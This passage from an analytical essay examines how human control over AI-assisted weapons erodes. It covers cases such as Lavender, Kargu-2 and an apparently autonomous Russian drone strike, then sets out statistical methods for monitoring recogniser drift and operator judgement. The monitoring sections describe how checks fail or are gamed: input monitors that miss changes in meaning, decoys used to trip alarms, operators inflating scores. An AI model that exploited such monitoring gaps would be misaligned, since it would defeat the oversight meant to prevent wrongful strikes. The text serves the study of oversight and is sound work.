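The case is poor evidence of drift, though Bode and Watts fairly treat it as evidence of how hard it is for people to work with complex automation. This was the first combat operation by an Aegis cruiser, so the crew had no long run of wartime successes to make them careless. The confusing change of track number was a design fault, and the Navy altered the displays after seven years of research. Commanders had deliberately loosened the rules of engagement after Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the Stark, in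 1987.

### Twenty seconds for a name

The most disputed claim about hurried checks concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used to pick out suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Its output resembles a target proposal, though Lavender isn't itself a weapon. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the military knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target. According to Abraham, officers used that time mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

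The military denied this account, telling the Guardian that it doesn't use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outlook India (2026) doesn't name Lavender but reports the military's general position that human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and commanders decide whether to strike.

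Both sides thus accept that the system existed. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long the examinations lasted. If the testimony is right, the check was almost useless, because confirming that someone is a man can't show that the software has mistaken a policeman for a fighter.

The kind of weakening depends on which parts of the two accounts are true. If the rules required a full examination and officers stopped doing one, the operators' judgement weakened through practical drift. Abraham's sources, however, said that the army decided to approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand.

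Speed is also a weaker excuse here than on a ship, because no incoming missile forced anyone to decide in 20 seconds whether a man belonged on the list. A hundred officers could have divided 37,000 names among themselves and spent ten minutes on each, in about 62 hours of work apiece. They would still have had to confirm where the person was, and who was nearby, just before an attack.

### Beyond the limits, and beyond the link

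A unit can also lose control of a weapon by using it in conditions that don't suit it. In July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. Investigators established the type of missile and traced the launcher to territory held by pro-Russian separatists, though Russia denies involvement. Documents from the Dutch Safety Board indicate that the launcher was operating alone in a field. A full battery also has a command vehicle and a larger radar, and a crew linked to other air defences can learn which aircraft are civilian. Experts quoted by Bode and Watts think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport, which is plausible but inferred. They also suspect that older Buks were poor at recognising civilian aircraft because they were designed for a war against NATO. The conditions of use had changed, but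 no published record shows what limits the crew had, and someone presumably chose to send the launcher out alone.

Jamming can remove the human more directly. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get authorisation, but couldn't get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. The operator had about ten seconds to decide, and he fired. The commander had reasons to blame one operator, so his account should be treated with caution. If it is accurate, the approval requirement failed when the link did, because the crew had no clear rule that no reply meant "don't fire". That would be a flaw in the procedure, and a single incident can't show that control weakened gradually.

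With drones, the same pressure can build up over months:

1. An operator chooses a vehicle and steers the drone all the way to it.
2. The enemy jams the last few hundred metres, so the army adds software that finishes the approach to the chosen vehicle. The drone is still semi-autonomous.
3. The jamming spreads, and the link now fails before the operator has chosen anything.
4. The unit must bring the drone home, lose it, or switch on a mode in which the software chooses.

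Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes Ukrainian drones that resist jamming and complete the final stage of an attack without an operator. This is the second step if a person chose the target. If crews then start using a mode in which the drone chooses the target, without a review and because they keep losing drones, both the rules and the conditions of use have drifted. If a commander orders that mode after a review, the change is deliberate.

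Outsiders often can't tell whether a weapon was in autonomous or manual mode. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone that waits in the air before diving on a target, to attack without human supervision. Its manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, points out that the company had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement is good evidence that the company claimed the drone could operate autonomously, but it doesn't establish which mode was used in Libya.

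In at least one reported case, the loss of human control appears to have been a deliberate choice rather than the result of gradual drift. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that ten quadcopters, sent towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, killed two Russian soldiers in a one-off test two years earlier. The claim rests on the manufacturer's word.

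### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall beside a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people. Kramer investigated the strike for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Ukrainian officers and drone experts told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to that filling station, and that its software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks.

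| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The strike killed three people | Ukrainian authorities, who first counted two dead, and later reporting | Established |
| Russian drones of this kind carry an Nvidia computer | Reporters saw two other, unexploded drones, and Nvidia identified the module from photographs | Established for those two |
| No pilot steered the drone | Ukrainian investigators found no antennas | Likely, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no pilot either |
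| The software chose the object | Ukrainian officials say that unencrypted code listed the types of target it had learned to recognise | Inferred, from an analysis by one side in the war |
| It was aiming at propane tanks | The same code, and the drone's path | Inferred, since it hit a wall |

For the third row, *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, notes that the missing antennas alone wouldn't prove that the drone chose its target. An analyst at CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, if the findings hold. Russia hasn't publicly confirmed autonomous targeting, according to Outlook India.

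If the Ukrainian findings are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, because the operator chose a filling station on a map and the drone selected the object to hit there. Local officials describe a series of trials in which Russia aimed new drones at fuel pumps, propane tanks and recruitment centres. People designed the drone to select its own target and sent it to a place that civilians use, so this was not a case of drift.

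That last choice also limits what the case proves about human control. A filling station can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, but nothing in Kramer's account suggests that this one did. A pilot who picked out the propane tanks on a screen would have had more control over the attack and might have turned away when the student came into view, but the order to attack the station would have been just as hard to justify.

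### Does practice lower the standard?

Bode argues that militaries gradually set how much control counts as enough through the way they use such weapons. States build and operate weapons that give the operator a certain role, while leaving the required amount of control open. If nobody objects, that role comes to seem normal, and people judge the next weapon against it. She calls the result a social norm, an understanding of what is appropriate that states often leave unwritten and seldom discuss in public. By the time diplomats define human control, decades of practice may have led people to accept little control as enough.

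Some evidence supports her. As Bode and Watts point out, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control. That even a group campaigning for a treaty accepts giving operators only a few seconds to veto suggests the practice has become respectable. The accidents also led to better displays and stricter firing rules, but not to a general rethink about automating air defence.

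But the campaigners pointed out that these weapons shoot at munitions, in fairly controlled surroundings, and that a person can override them. Someone could accept Phalanx on those grounds and still reject a drone that searches a town for vehicles to attack. To show that practice lowers the standard, Bode would need cases in which officials approved a weak role for an operator because operators of an older weapon already had one. The three pressures she describes (poor awareness of the situation, complexity and lack of time) show that operators' control is often poor, but not that anyone used this as a precedent.

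Lawyers also reply that soldiers' habits don't change what the law requires. Habits that armies keep quiet about are poor evidence of the shared legal belief that customary law requires. They also count for little under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, where later practice bears on a treaty's interpretation when it establishes that the parties agree about its meaning. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice said that conduct contrary to a rule should generally be treated as a breach of it, not as a sign of a new rule. Careless approvals, however common, therefore don't remove an attacker's duty to verify the target.

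The reply is correct about the law, but it doesn't refute most of Bode's argument, because she also distinguishes social norms from legal ones. Social norms can affect how people interpret the law's open terms. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and what seems feasible to an officer depends partly on what other units do. Suppose a lawyer has to decide whether 24 seconds per proposal is enough for the invented unit's operators. If every neighbouring unit allows 20 seconds, 24 will look generous, although no state has agreed to such a standard and the law hasn't changed. The lawyer will find it much harder to consider 24 seconds generous if the unit's approval papers record two minutes.

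## How can changes in the software and its conditions of use be detected?

A lawyer can check the two minutes in the approval papers with a clock, but the error rate is much harder to check because a wrong target proposal looks just like a right one on the operator's screen. If the share of wrong proposals doubles from the 4% found in the tests to 8%, the crew may not notice for weeks. The unit can find out sooner by comparing its drones' current sensor data and target proposals with those from the tests.

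### Why recognition gets worse

The drone's recogniser, the part of the software that finds and labels objects, learned from example pictures which patterns go with which label. Some of these patterns are shortcuts. If nearly every military truck in the examples stood on bare ground, the recogniser may respond partly to the ground, in which case it will do worse in a snowy forest.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of camouflage on object recognition for the Dutch research organisation TNO. They trained a recogniser on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on similar vehicles but only 56.8 on camouflaged ones, on a measure that rewards both the right label and an accurate box around the vehicle. Foliage lowered the score most, followed by netting. Most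 of the vehicles were still clearly visible, but the recogniser confused similar types. The camouflage test included the American M1A2 and Russian T-90 tanks, and in a war, confusing such types could lead to an attack on a friendly tank. However, the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, so the scores can't be used to work out what share of a drone's proposals would be wrong.

*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists road networks, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle among the causes of lower accuracy when detecting vehicles from the air. Infrared cameras help at night, but their images also vary with weather, altitude, time of day and the sensor itself (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026). A radar recogniser also has to cope with electronic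 jamming (*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, 2025). A scratched lens or an ageing infrared sensor changes every image slightly, and an enemy can build decoys to fool the recogniser.

Updates can cause harm even when nobody intends to change the recogniser. According to the US Department of Defense (DoD) *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), AI-enabled software can react strongly to small changes in its input, and frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalise from any one test. In its manual for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, DoD (2024) also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different hardware. If the invented unit's manufacturer switched to a cheaper onboard computer and shrank the recogniser to fit, testers would need to measure the unit's error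 rates again.

### The same picture with a different answer

Snow changes the picture of a military truck, but the right label is still "military truck". Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in P(x), the mix of pictures x that the recogniser receives. If an army sells its old trucks to farmers, the pictures stay the same and the recogniser labels them as before, but many of the trucks are no longer lawful targets. This is concept drift, a change in P(y | x), the probability that y is the right answer given picture x.

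| Change | Do the pictures change? | Does the right answer to the same picture change? | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow covers the fields | Yes | No | Comparing new pictures with old ones |
| A lens gets scratched | Yes | No | Comparing new pictures with old ones |
| Farmers buy old army trucks | No | Yes | Finding out what a sample of objects really were |
| The enemy puts out lifelike decoys | Hardly | Yes | Finding out what a sample of objects really were |
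| An update alters the recogniser | No | No | Running the old test pictures again |

A monitor that tracks only a system's inputs can miss a change in what they mean. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tested this with fraud records, a civilian field in which the truth also arrives late. The researchers kept the inputs the same but relabelled more and more fraudulent cases as honest, until the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%. Their monitor detected nothing in any of five periods. A more sophisticated comparison of inputs wouldn't have helped, because the inputs hadn't changed.

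Someone who follows the war therefore has to ask from time to time whether the label still fits the orders. The DoD's toolkit for responsible AI, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, lists among its monitoring tasks that teams should ensure "the task specification remains valid". For the invented unit, that means asking an intelligence officer, "Who is driving these trucks now?"

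### What to record

Monitoring starts before approval, when testers should save their test pictures with the right answers, the error rates for each type of target and terrain, and a record of the exact software version, settings and camera. The DoD manual requires versioning of both data and models, and an independent set of test data that the developers never see. After every update, testers can run the saved pictures through the new version on the drone's own computer. If the old version made 40 wrong proposals on those pictures and the new one makes 80, the update caused the increase, and testers can find this out without waiting for a strike. They should also compare results for each vehicle type, because an update that reduces errors on tanks but increases them on lorries could leave the total at 40.

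In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary programme called "Targeting AI" through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found that the rules did not clearly require a record linking each release to its training data, model and settings. Without such a record, investigators may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software exploit, poisoned data or a tampered model. Only one of the two researchers coded the rules, so the results are more an informed opinion than a measurement.

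In service, the drone should log every target proposal with its picture, label, confidence, time, place, software version and mode, along with the operator's answer. The log should include rejected proposals because operators rejected 32 of the 40 wrong proposals in the invented unit's tests. Separate tests should measure how well operators catch such errors.

Complete logs are hard to assemble. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered experts' views, mainly on generative AI. They found that logs scattered across parts of a system were a common obstacle. The invented unit may have its logs split between the drone, the operator's console and headquarters. Even a complete log of proposals leaves out the vehicles that the recogniser missed, so someone must also search a sample of the raw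 footage for them.

### Flights outside the approved limits

Comparing each flight with the limits of use is the easiest check, because it doesn't require knowing what the drone hit. After landing, a program can compare the target types, area, duration and number of attacks in the log with those in the approval. The army must first define "open country" in measurable terms, such as no more than two houses within 500 metres of the target. If 2% of the proposals break that limit in March, 9% in April and 31% in May, the front has probably moved into the villages, and the baseline no longer matches the conditions of use.

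The check can only find departures from written limits. If an approval doesn't mention snow, for example, a program has nothing to compare a snowy flight with.

A unit can also stay within every limit while the mix of its missions changes. Suppose 3% of the invented unit's proposals are wrong by day and 13% at dusk, and 90% of the test flights were by day and 10% at dusk. The overall share of wrong proposals in the tests is then 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 13% = 4%. If the unit later flies 70% of its missions at dusk, the share rises to 10%, although the software is the same and every flight is within the limits. The baseline should therefore record the mix of conditions as well as their limits.

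### Comparing new pictures with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two batches of measurements, such as the brightness of pictures. For every level of brightness x, the tester works out F(x), the share of pictures that are no brighter than x, once for the baseline pictures and once for the new ones. The test result D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = largest value of |F_baseline(x) − F_new(x)|

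Suppose that 30% of the baseline pictures and 60% of the new ones are darker than a certain level, and that no other level gives a larger difference. D is then 0.30. Small batches often differ from the baseline by chance, so the alarm threshold depends on batch size. With 1,000 baseline pictures and a 5% chance of a false alarm, D must exceed about 0.34 for a batch of 16 new pictures, 0.24 for 32 and 0.18 for 64. A D of 0.30 would therefore raise an alarm for a batch of 32 but not for a batch of 16.

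Testers usually compare many numbers that the recogniser computes from each picture, so they need a stricter alarm limit for each number to keep false alarms rare. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried eight batch tests of this general kind on civilian aerial pictures. Their smallest recogniser's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on pictures from another collection. The tests generally detected the change more often as the batch grew from 16 to 64 pictures, although one worked well with 16. At 30 proposals an hour, a drone needs about half an hour to fill a batch of 16 and over two hours to fill a batch of 64. The reported detection rate covers only batches that had changed, so it doesn't show how often the tests would raise false alarms.

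They also tried methods that judge each picture alone, in at most a few thousandths of a second. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, these methods picked out the unfamiliar one only 71% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports 83% for telling driving pictures in bad conditions from normal ones. This accuracy may be enough to warn an operator of unusual conditions, but not to decide whether a drone is fit for use.

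The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has other weaknesses besides missing changes of meaning. If a school bus appears in 2% of the new pictures and the rest are as before, the bus can widen the gap the test measures by at most 0.02, however bad it would be to attack it. The test also assumes that the pictures are independent, but 64 frames from one flight may all show the same truck, so the unit should use one picture per object.

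It also reacts to harmless changes, such as spring grass that doesn't confuse the recogniser. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests a way to allow for ordinary variation, though for command software rather than target recognition.

In that 2026 paper, testers run the system repeatedly on the same task under fixed conditions and treat only results outside the normal range as drift. The invented unit could similarly compare its baseline flights with one another to see how much ordinary days differ.

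Some newer methods test for harm more directly. The test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm only if errors have risen too far above their level before deployment. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes disagreement between models as a common monitoring tool. If two recognisers that agreed on the test pictures give different labels in service, at least one is wrong. This check can miss a good decoy, because the decoy may fool both recognisers.

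### Adding up wrong proposals

To measure the share of wrong proposals, reviewers have to draw a random sample of all proposals, including rejected ones, and find out what each object really was. They can then add up the results in a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), a medical paper, traces to work by Page in 1954.

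Suppose the invented unit wants to know when its share of wrong proposals has risen from 4% to 8%. A wrong proposal is twice as likely at 8% as at 4%, so each one adds ln(0.08/0.04) = ln 2, or about 0.693. A right proposal is slightly less likely at 8%, so each one adds ln(0.92/0.96), or about −0.043. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score of the latest checked proposal)

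Without the floor at zero, a winter with few errors would push the sum far below zero, and a rise in errors in spring would go unnoticed until the sum had climbed back. Each wrong proposal raises the sum by about as much as 16 right ones lower it. The sum therefore keeps returning to zero at a 4% error rate, where there are 24 right proposals for every wrong one, but climbs at 8%, where there are fewer than 12.

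The unit sets the alarm at 3. At that point, the results since the sum was last zero are about 20 times as likely with an error rate of 8% as with one of 4%. Four wrong proposals in a row raise the sum from zero to 2.77, and a fifth triggers the alarm. Five wrong proposals among 15, in any order, also trigger it.

A standard approximation gives the average waiting times. The sum gains 0.0163 per check on average at 8%, and without the floor it would lose 0.0131 per check at 4%. With the alarm at h:

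checks until detection ≈ (h + e^−h − 1) / 0.0163

checks between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.0131

For h = 3, these are about 125 and 1,200. The true figures are somewhat higher because the approximation leaves out how far the last wrong proposal pushes the sum past the alarm level.

| Alarm level | Checks until detection of a rise to 8% | Checks between false alarms | Extra wrong engagements before the alarm |
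|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 330 | 6 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 4 | 185 | 3,800 | 15 |

The last column assumes that reviewers check one proposal in ten and that operators still reject 80% of the wrong proposals. With the alarm set at 3, the unit makes 1,250 proposals before the alarm goes off, and 20 of them become wrong engagements, 10 more than usual. If reviewers checked every proposal, there would be about one extra wrong engagement, so hiring more reviewers may save more lives than adjusting the alarm.

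A lower alarm level detects trouble sooner but raises more false alarms, and staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. The right balance depends partly on what the unit must do when an alarm is raised. Smaller changes take longer to detect. By the same approximation, detecting a rise from 4% to 6% would take about 270 checks.

If a fresh test is run every week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports that in simulations, naive repeated testing raised many false alarms, while CUSUM methods stayed close to their intended false-alarm rate.

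A CUSUM can also use the software's stated confidence. The chart in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. In a civilian image experiment, it raised no alarm until a new subtype of object appeared. The chart needs no access to the software's internals, which suits an army that has bought a product it cannot inspect.

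The 2024 DoD manual calls for "timely detection of data drift", a monitoring plan and criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, but doesn't define how soon is timely. Lugo and Davis likewise found that the American rules only partly specify drift detection and performance thresholds. An army using a CUSUM must therefore choose for itself the size of increase to detect and the alarm level.

### When nobody learns what the drone hit

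All these calculations work only if reviewers can find out the truth. Even in civilian use, this information is often late, expensive or unavailable, according to Rao and colleagues. After a strike, a burnt-out wreck may not reveal whether the truck carried ammunition or food. Analysts can look at the recording again, but an image that the software misclassified may mislead them too. Later reconnaissance, reports from inhabitants and inspections of captured ground provide better evidence, but may take weeks to arrive.

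Some proposals are also easier to check than others. Suppose the invented unit learns the truth about all 80 rejected objects, which its drones can keep watching, but about only a quarter of the 920 attacked ones. It would find 32 wrong proposals among the 80 and 2 among the 230 attacked objects it checked, or 34 in 310 (11%). The real share is still 4%, so the CUSUM would soon raise a false alarm. If the unit checked only attacked objects, it would find less than 1% wrong, and less than 2% even after the real share had doubled, so the alarm would almost never sound.

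Doctors face a similar problem when a prediction leads them to treat a patient and the treatment changes the outcome. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* warns that a naive chart may then raise too many or too few alarms, and gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. The invented unit investigates one attack in four, so it could similarly count each investigated attack four times. That gives 2 × 4 + 32 = 40 wrong proposals in 1,000, which is the correct rate of 4%.

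The correction works only if the investigated wrecks resemble the others, and wrecks on captured ground may not. Without that assumption, the unit knows that 34 proposals were wrong but not how many of the 690 unresolved ones were, so the true share of wrong proposals could be anywhere from 3.4% to 72.4%. Reviewers should therefore record unresolved cases as unknown, not as correct.

Staged trials avoid the problem because the testers know what every object is. The unit can park its own trucks, some borrowed lorries and a few decoys behind the front and fly a drone over them. However, the testers can test only the tricks they have thought of.

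### Few attacks, clever enemies and broken links

If a unit's drones make five proposals a day and reviewers check one in ten, the unit needs 250 days to reach 125 checks. Pooling the results of ten such units that use the same software cuts this to 25 days. But if only one of the ten has moved into difficult terrain and its share of wrong proposals has doubled, the share in the pool rises only from 4% to 4.4%, which would barely affect the CUSUM. The army should therefore keep a CUSUM for each unit as well as one for the pool.

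Enemies also change their methods in response. Stein and colleagues added artificial pictures of camouflage to the recogniser's training, which raised its score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, still well below the 86.6 without camouflage. An enemy who notices the improvement can try something else. New tricks may appear only occasionally, which delays a CUSUM alarm. If the enemy puts out 20 decoys the night before an offensive, the attacks may be over before any reviewer has checked a proposal. An enemy who knows about the alarm might even set it off with cheap decoys to ground the drones.

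An interviewee in *Trends*, an article on military testing in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, observes that "the data drifts, adversaries adapt, and comms can drop". When the link drops, the drone can store its log on board, but the log is lost if the drone doesn't return. The lost flights are probably those with the worst jamming or weather. For example, if 4% of proposals are wrong on the 80 flights that return and 14% on the 20 that don't, and each flight makes equally many proposals, the true share of wrong proposals is 6%, but the share calculated from the surviving logs is 4%. The unit should therefore track the share of flights with missing logs and treat a rise as a warning in itself.

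### Finding the cause

*TRACE* (2026) criticizes standard drift detection because it watches one model's error rate, so an alarm can't show which part of a larger system caused a change. But its own method uses the true answer at every step, which a unit at the front rarely has. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) suggests combining several indirect sources of evidence for civilian digital twins (live computer models of physical systems). It also warns that adapting a model directly from incomplete feedback can add new errors.

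The invented unit can narrow down the cause with the records it already has. Technicians first run the stored test pictures through the recogniser on a drone from the front. If it makes more mistakes than it did at approval, the software or the computer has changed. If it doesn't, they point the camera at a test chart in the hangar and compare the picture with one from the approval file. If the pictures match, the cause probably lies outside the drone, in the terrain, the weather or the enemy's behaviour, and technicians can use the flight logs to decide where to look first.

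## How can one tell whether the operator still exercises judgement?

Technicians can't test an operator's judgement in a hangar as they can a drone's software and camera. The log shows when the operator pressed "approve" or "reject". A unit that wants to know whether he still thinks before pressing will probably start by counting his approvals.

### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose that over one winter, the share of wrong proposals in the invented unit rises from 4% to 8%. The operators, who rejected 80% of the wrong proposals in the tests, now reject 50% of them. They still reject 5% of the right ones.

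| Invented unit, per 1,000 proposals | At approval | After the winter |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals | 960 | 920 |
| Wrong proposals | 40 | 80 |
| Right ones rejected | 48 | 46 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 32 | 40 |
| All approvals | 920 | 914 |
| Wrong engagements | 8 | 40 |

Wrong engagements have risen fivefold, but the approval rate has fallen only from 92.0% to 91.4%. Chance typically moves the rate by about a percentage point from one batch of 1,000 proposals to the next, so nobody would notice the drop. The two faults have nearly offsetting effects on the rate, because worse software gives the operators more proposals that they should reject, and less careful operators reject a smaller share of them.

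Inspecting only the rejected proposals would also mislead a reviewer, who would conclude that the operators had improved. At approval, 32 of the 80 rejected objects (40%) were wrong targets. After the winter, 40 of 86 (47%) were.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If the software never made a mistake, a perfect operator would approve everything. A quota such as "reject at least 5%" would then make the operator reject lawful targets, and the operator could meet it without looking at a single picture.

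### Ability and caution

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, uses the two rejection rates to measure separately how well people can distinguish two things and how cautious they are. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies it to airport screeners, who decide within seconds whether a bag needs a second search.

The theory assumes that every picture gives the operator some impression of how wrong the proposal looks. Wrong proposals look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and the operator rejects whatever looks worse than some limit of his own. The distance between the groups, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures his ability:

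d′ = z(share of wrong proposals rejected) − z(share of right proposals rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.80) is 0.84, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Operators who decided by tossing a coin would have a d′ of 0. At approval, d′ was 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. After the winter it is 0 + 1.64, or about 1.6.

Operators whose d′ was still 2.5 could also let half the wrong proposals through, but they would then reject only about 0.6% of the right ones. They could tell right from wrong proposals as well as before but would want to be surer before rejecting one, perhaps because their commander complains about lost targets. The unit should then talk to the commander. In the example, though, the operators still reject 5% of the right proposals, so they have become worse at telling the two apart. The cause may be fatigue, a heavier workload or a poor screen.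 The enemy may also have started using lifelike decoys, which would lower d′ even if the operators were as careful as ever. To rule that out, the unit needs test cases whose difficulty stays the same.

Operators can easily game a score that counts only the wrong proposals they catch. With a d′ of 1.6, they could get back to catching 80% of wrong proposals by also rejecting about 21% of the right ones (some 190 of 920 lawful targets). This wouldn't improve their d′, so measuring d′ reveals the trick. But a unit can still inflate d′ by filing awkward cases as "unresolved" so that they don't count.

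### Time, knowledge and reasons

A careful operator spends longer on a half-hidden truck than on a tank in an empty field. Testers can grade a set of pictures for difficulty before the unit sees them. If operators spent 20 seconds on the easy pictures and 70 on the hard ones when the system was approved, and now spend 12 and 14, they have probably stopped examining the hard ones. An average time, such as the disputed 20 seconds per name reported for Lavender, is weaker evidence because both practice and carelessness shorten it. Operators who know they are being timed can also wait before clicking. The log could record whether they zoomed in or opened the map, though people can do both without thinking.

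An instructor can test what an operator knows about the area by freezing a simulator without warning, blanking the screen and asking where the nearest clinic is, what came down the road in the last five minutes, or how old the picture is. An operator who only checks that the label fits the shape on the screen won't know. Crews will share the answers if the questions never change, so instructors need a large stock of questions. An operator may also know about the clinic and still ignore it when deciding, so a good score doesn't prove that the operator is exercising judgement.

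Asking people for their reasons can reveal whether they used their own judgement, if they answer frankly. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment from 2020, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group. Almost nobody who judged without advice chose person C. When the researchers told others that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C. Asked why, those who did so all said that they trusted the AI, one of them because it "does not lie".

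Operators who know that such an answer counts against them will write a stock phrase instead. A reviewer could catch this by showing a colleague the written reason and four pictures from the same shift, and asking which picture the reason describes. If the colleague is right only a quarter of the time, as guessing would achieve, the operator has been using stock phrases. But operators could pass this check by adding an irrelevant detail, such as a leaning telegraph pole, so someone who knows the law still has to read a sample of the reasons.

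### Planting wrong proposals

Airports have a similar problem, because real bombs and guns rarely turn up in luggage. Many use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray pictures of weapons into the pictures of some passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require it. It is meant to keep screeners in practice, and it also identifies those who miss too many of the inserted weapons.

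If testers planted wrong proposals, the hypothetical unit would learn at once whether the operator catches them, because the testers already know which proposals are wrong. If the unit relied on genuine errors instead, at an error rate of 4% it would need about 425 proposals to collect 17 wrong ones. At five proposals a day that takes 85 days, and reviewers must then work out which proposals were wrong.

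Suppose the testers plant 17 wrong proposals and raise an alarm if the operators reject 10 or fewer. If p is the operators' true rejection rate, the chance that they reject exactly k of the 17 is

C(17, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(17 − k)

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 17. Adding up the results for k = 0 to 10 gives the chance of an alarm. Operators who are still at 80% reject between 13 and 14 on average, but set off the alarm about 4% of the time through bad luck. Operators who have fallen to 50% set it off about 83% of the time.

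| Test | Alarm if still at 80% | Alarm if fallen to 60% | Alarm if fallen to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 planted, alarm at 10 or fewer rejections | 4% | 55% | 83% |
| 40 planted, alarm at 26 or fewer rejections | 2% | 79% | 98% |

The small test is good at detecting a collapse in judgement but poor at detecting a moderate decline. If the unit runs it every month, operators who haven't changed have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A single alarm is therefore a reason to test again before blaming anyone. The unit could also add up the results over time with a CUSUM, as it does for the software's errors.

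Each operator also needs to take the full set of test cases, because a group average can hide one weak operator. If four operators catch 90% of wrong proposals and a fifth catches 40%, their average is 80%, the figure in the approval papers. Sharing 17 cases among the five gives each of them only three or four, which is far too few to identify the weak one.

Planted cases are only useful if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that projected weapons sometimes look unrealistic, because of visible flaws in the image or implausible scenes, which could make the method less effective. A drone operator who learns to spot a pasted-in lorry could catch every planted case and still approve every real lorry. Operators may also share the pictures with each other, and a commander who chooses the cases will be tempted to pick easy ones. Testers from outside the unit should therefore choose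 the cases, make them as hard to spot as the system's real mistakes, and mix in planted proposals that are correct, so that operators can't score well by rejecting everything that looks odd.

The test also changes what it measures. Adding 17 wrong proposals to 1,000 ordinary ones raises the share of wrong proposals the operators see from 4% to 5.6%, which may make them more alert. That would be welcome, but the score would then apply only to operators who expect to be tested.

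### False targets on a live screen

A screener who misses a projected gun only lets a harmless bag through, but a drone operator who misses a planted truck orders an attack. To plant cases in live operations, the army would need an interlock that catches the approval and holds back the weapon every time, because a single failure would send the munition to whatever stood at those coordinates.

Even with a perfect interlock, an operator who knows that some targets are fake has less reason to worry about a doubtful one, because if it is fake, his mistake will hurt nobody. The test could therefore cause the carelessness it is meant to detect. The operator might also mistake a real military truck for a fake and let it go, or miss a bus driving up to a real target while he studies a fake one. If the console shares its data, an artillery battery elsewhere might fire at a fake target.

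These risks seem too high on any flight that carries a weapon. The unit can avoid them with a simulator, replaying recorded flights on the usual console with the weapon link physically disconnected, preferably at the end of a long shift, when operators are as tired as they get at work.

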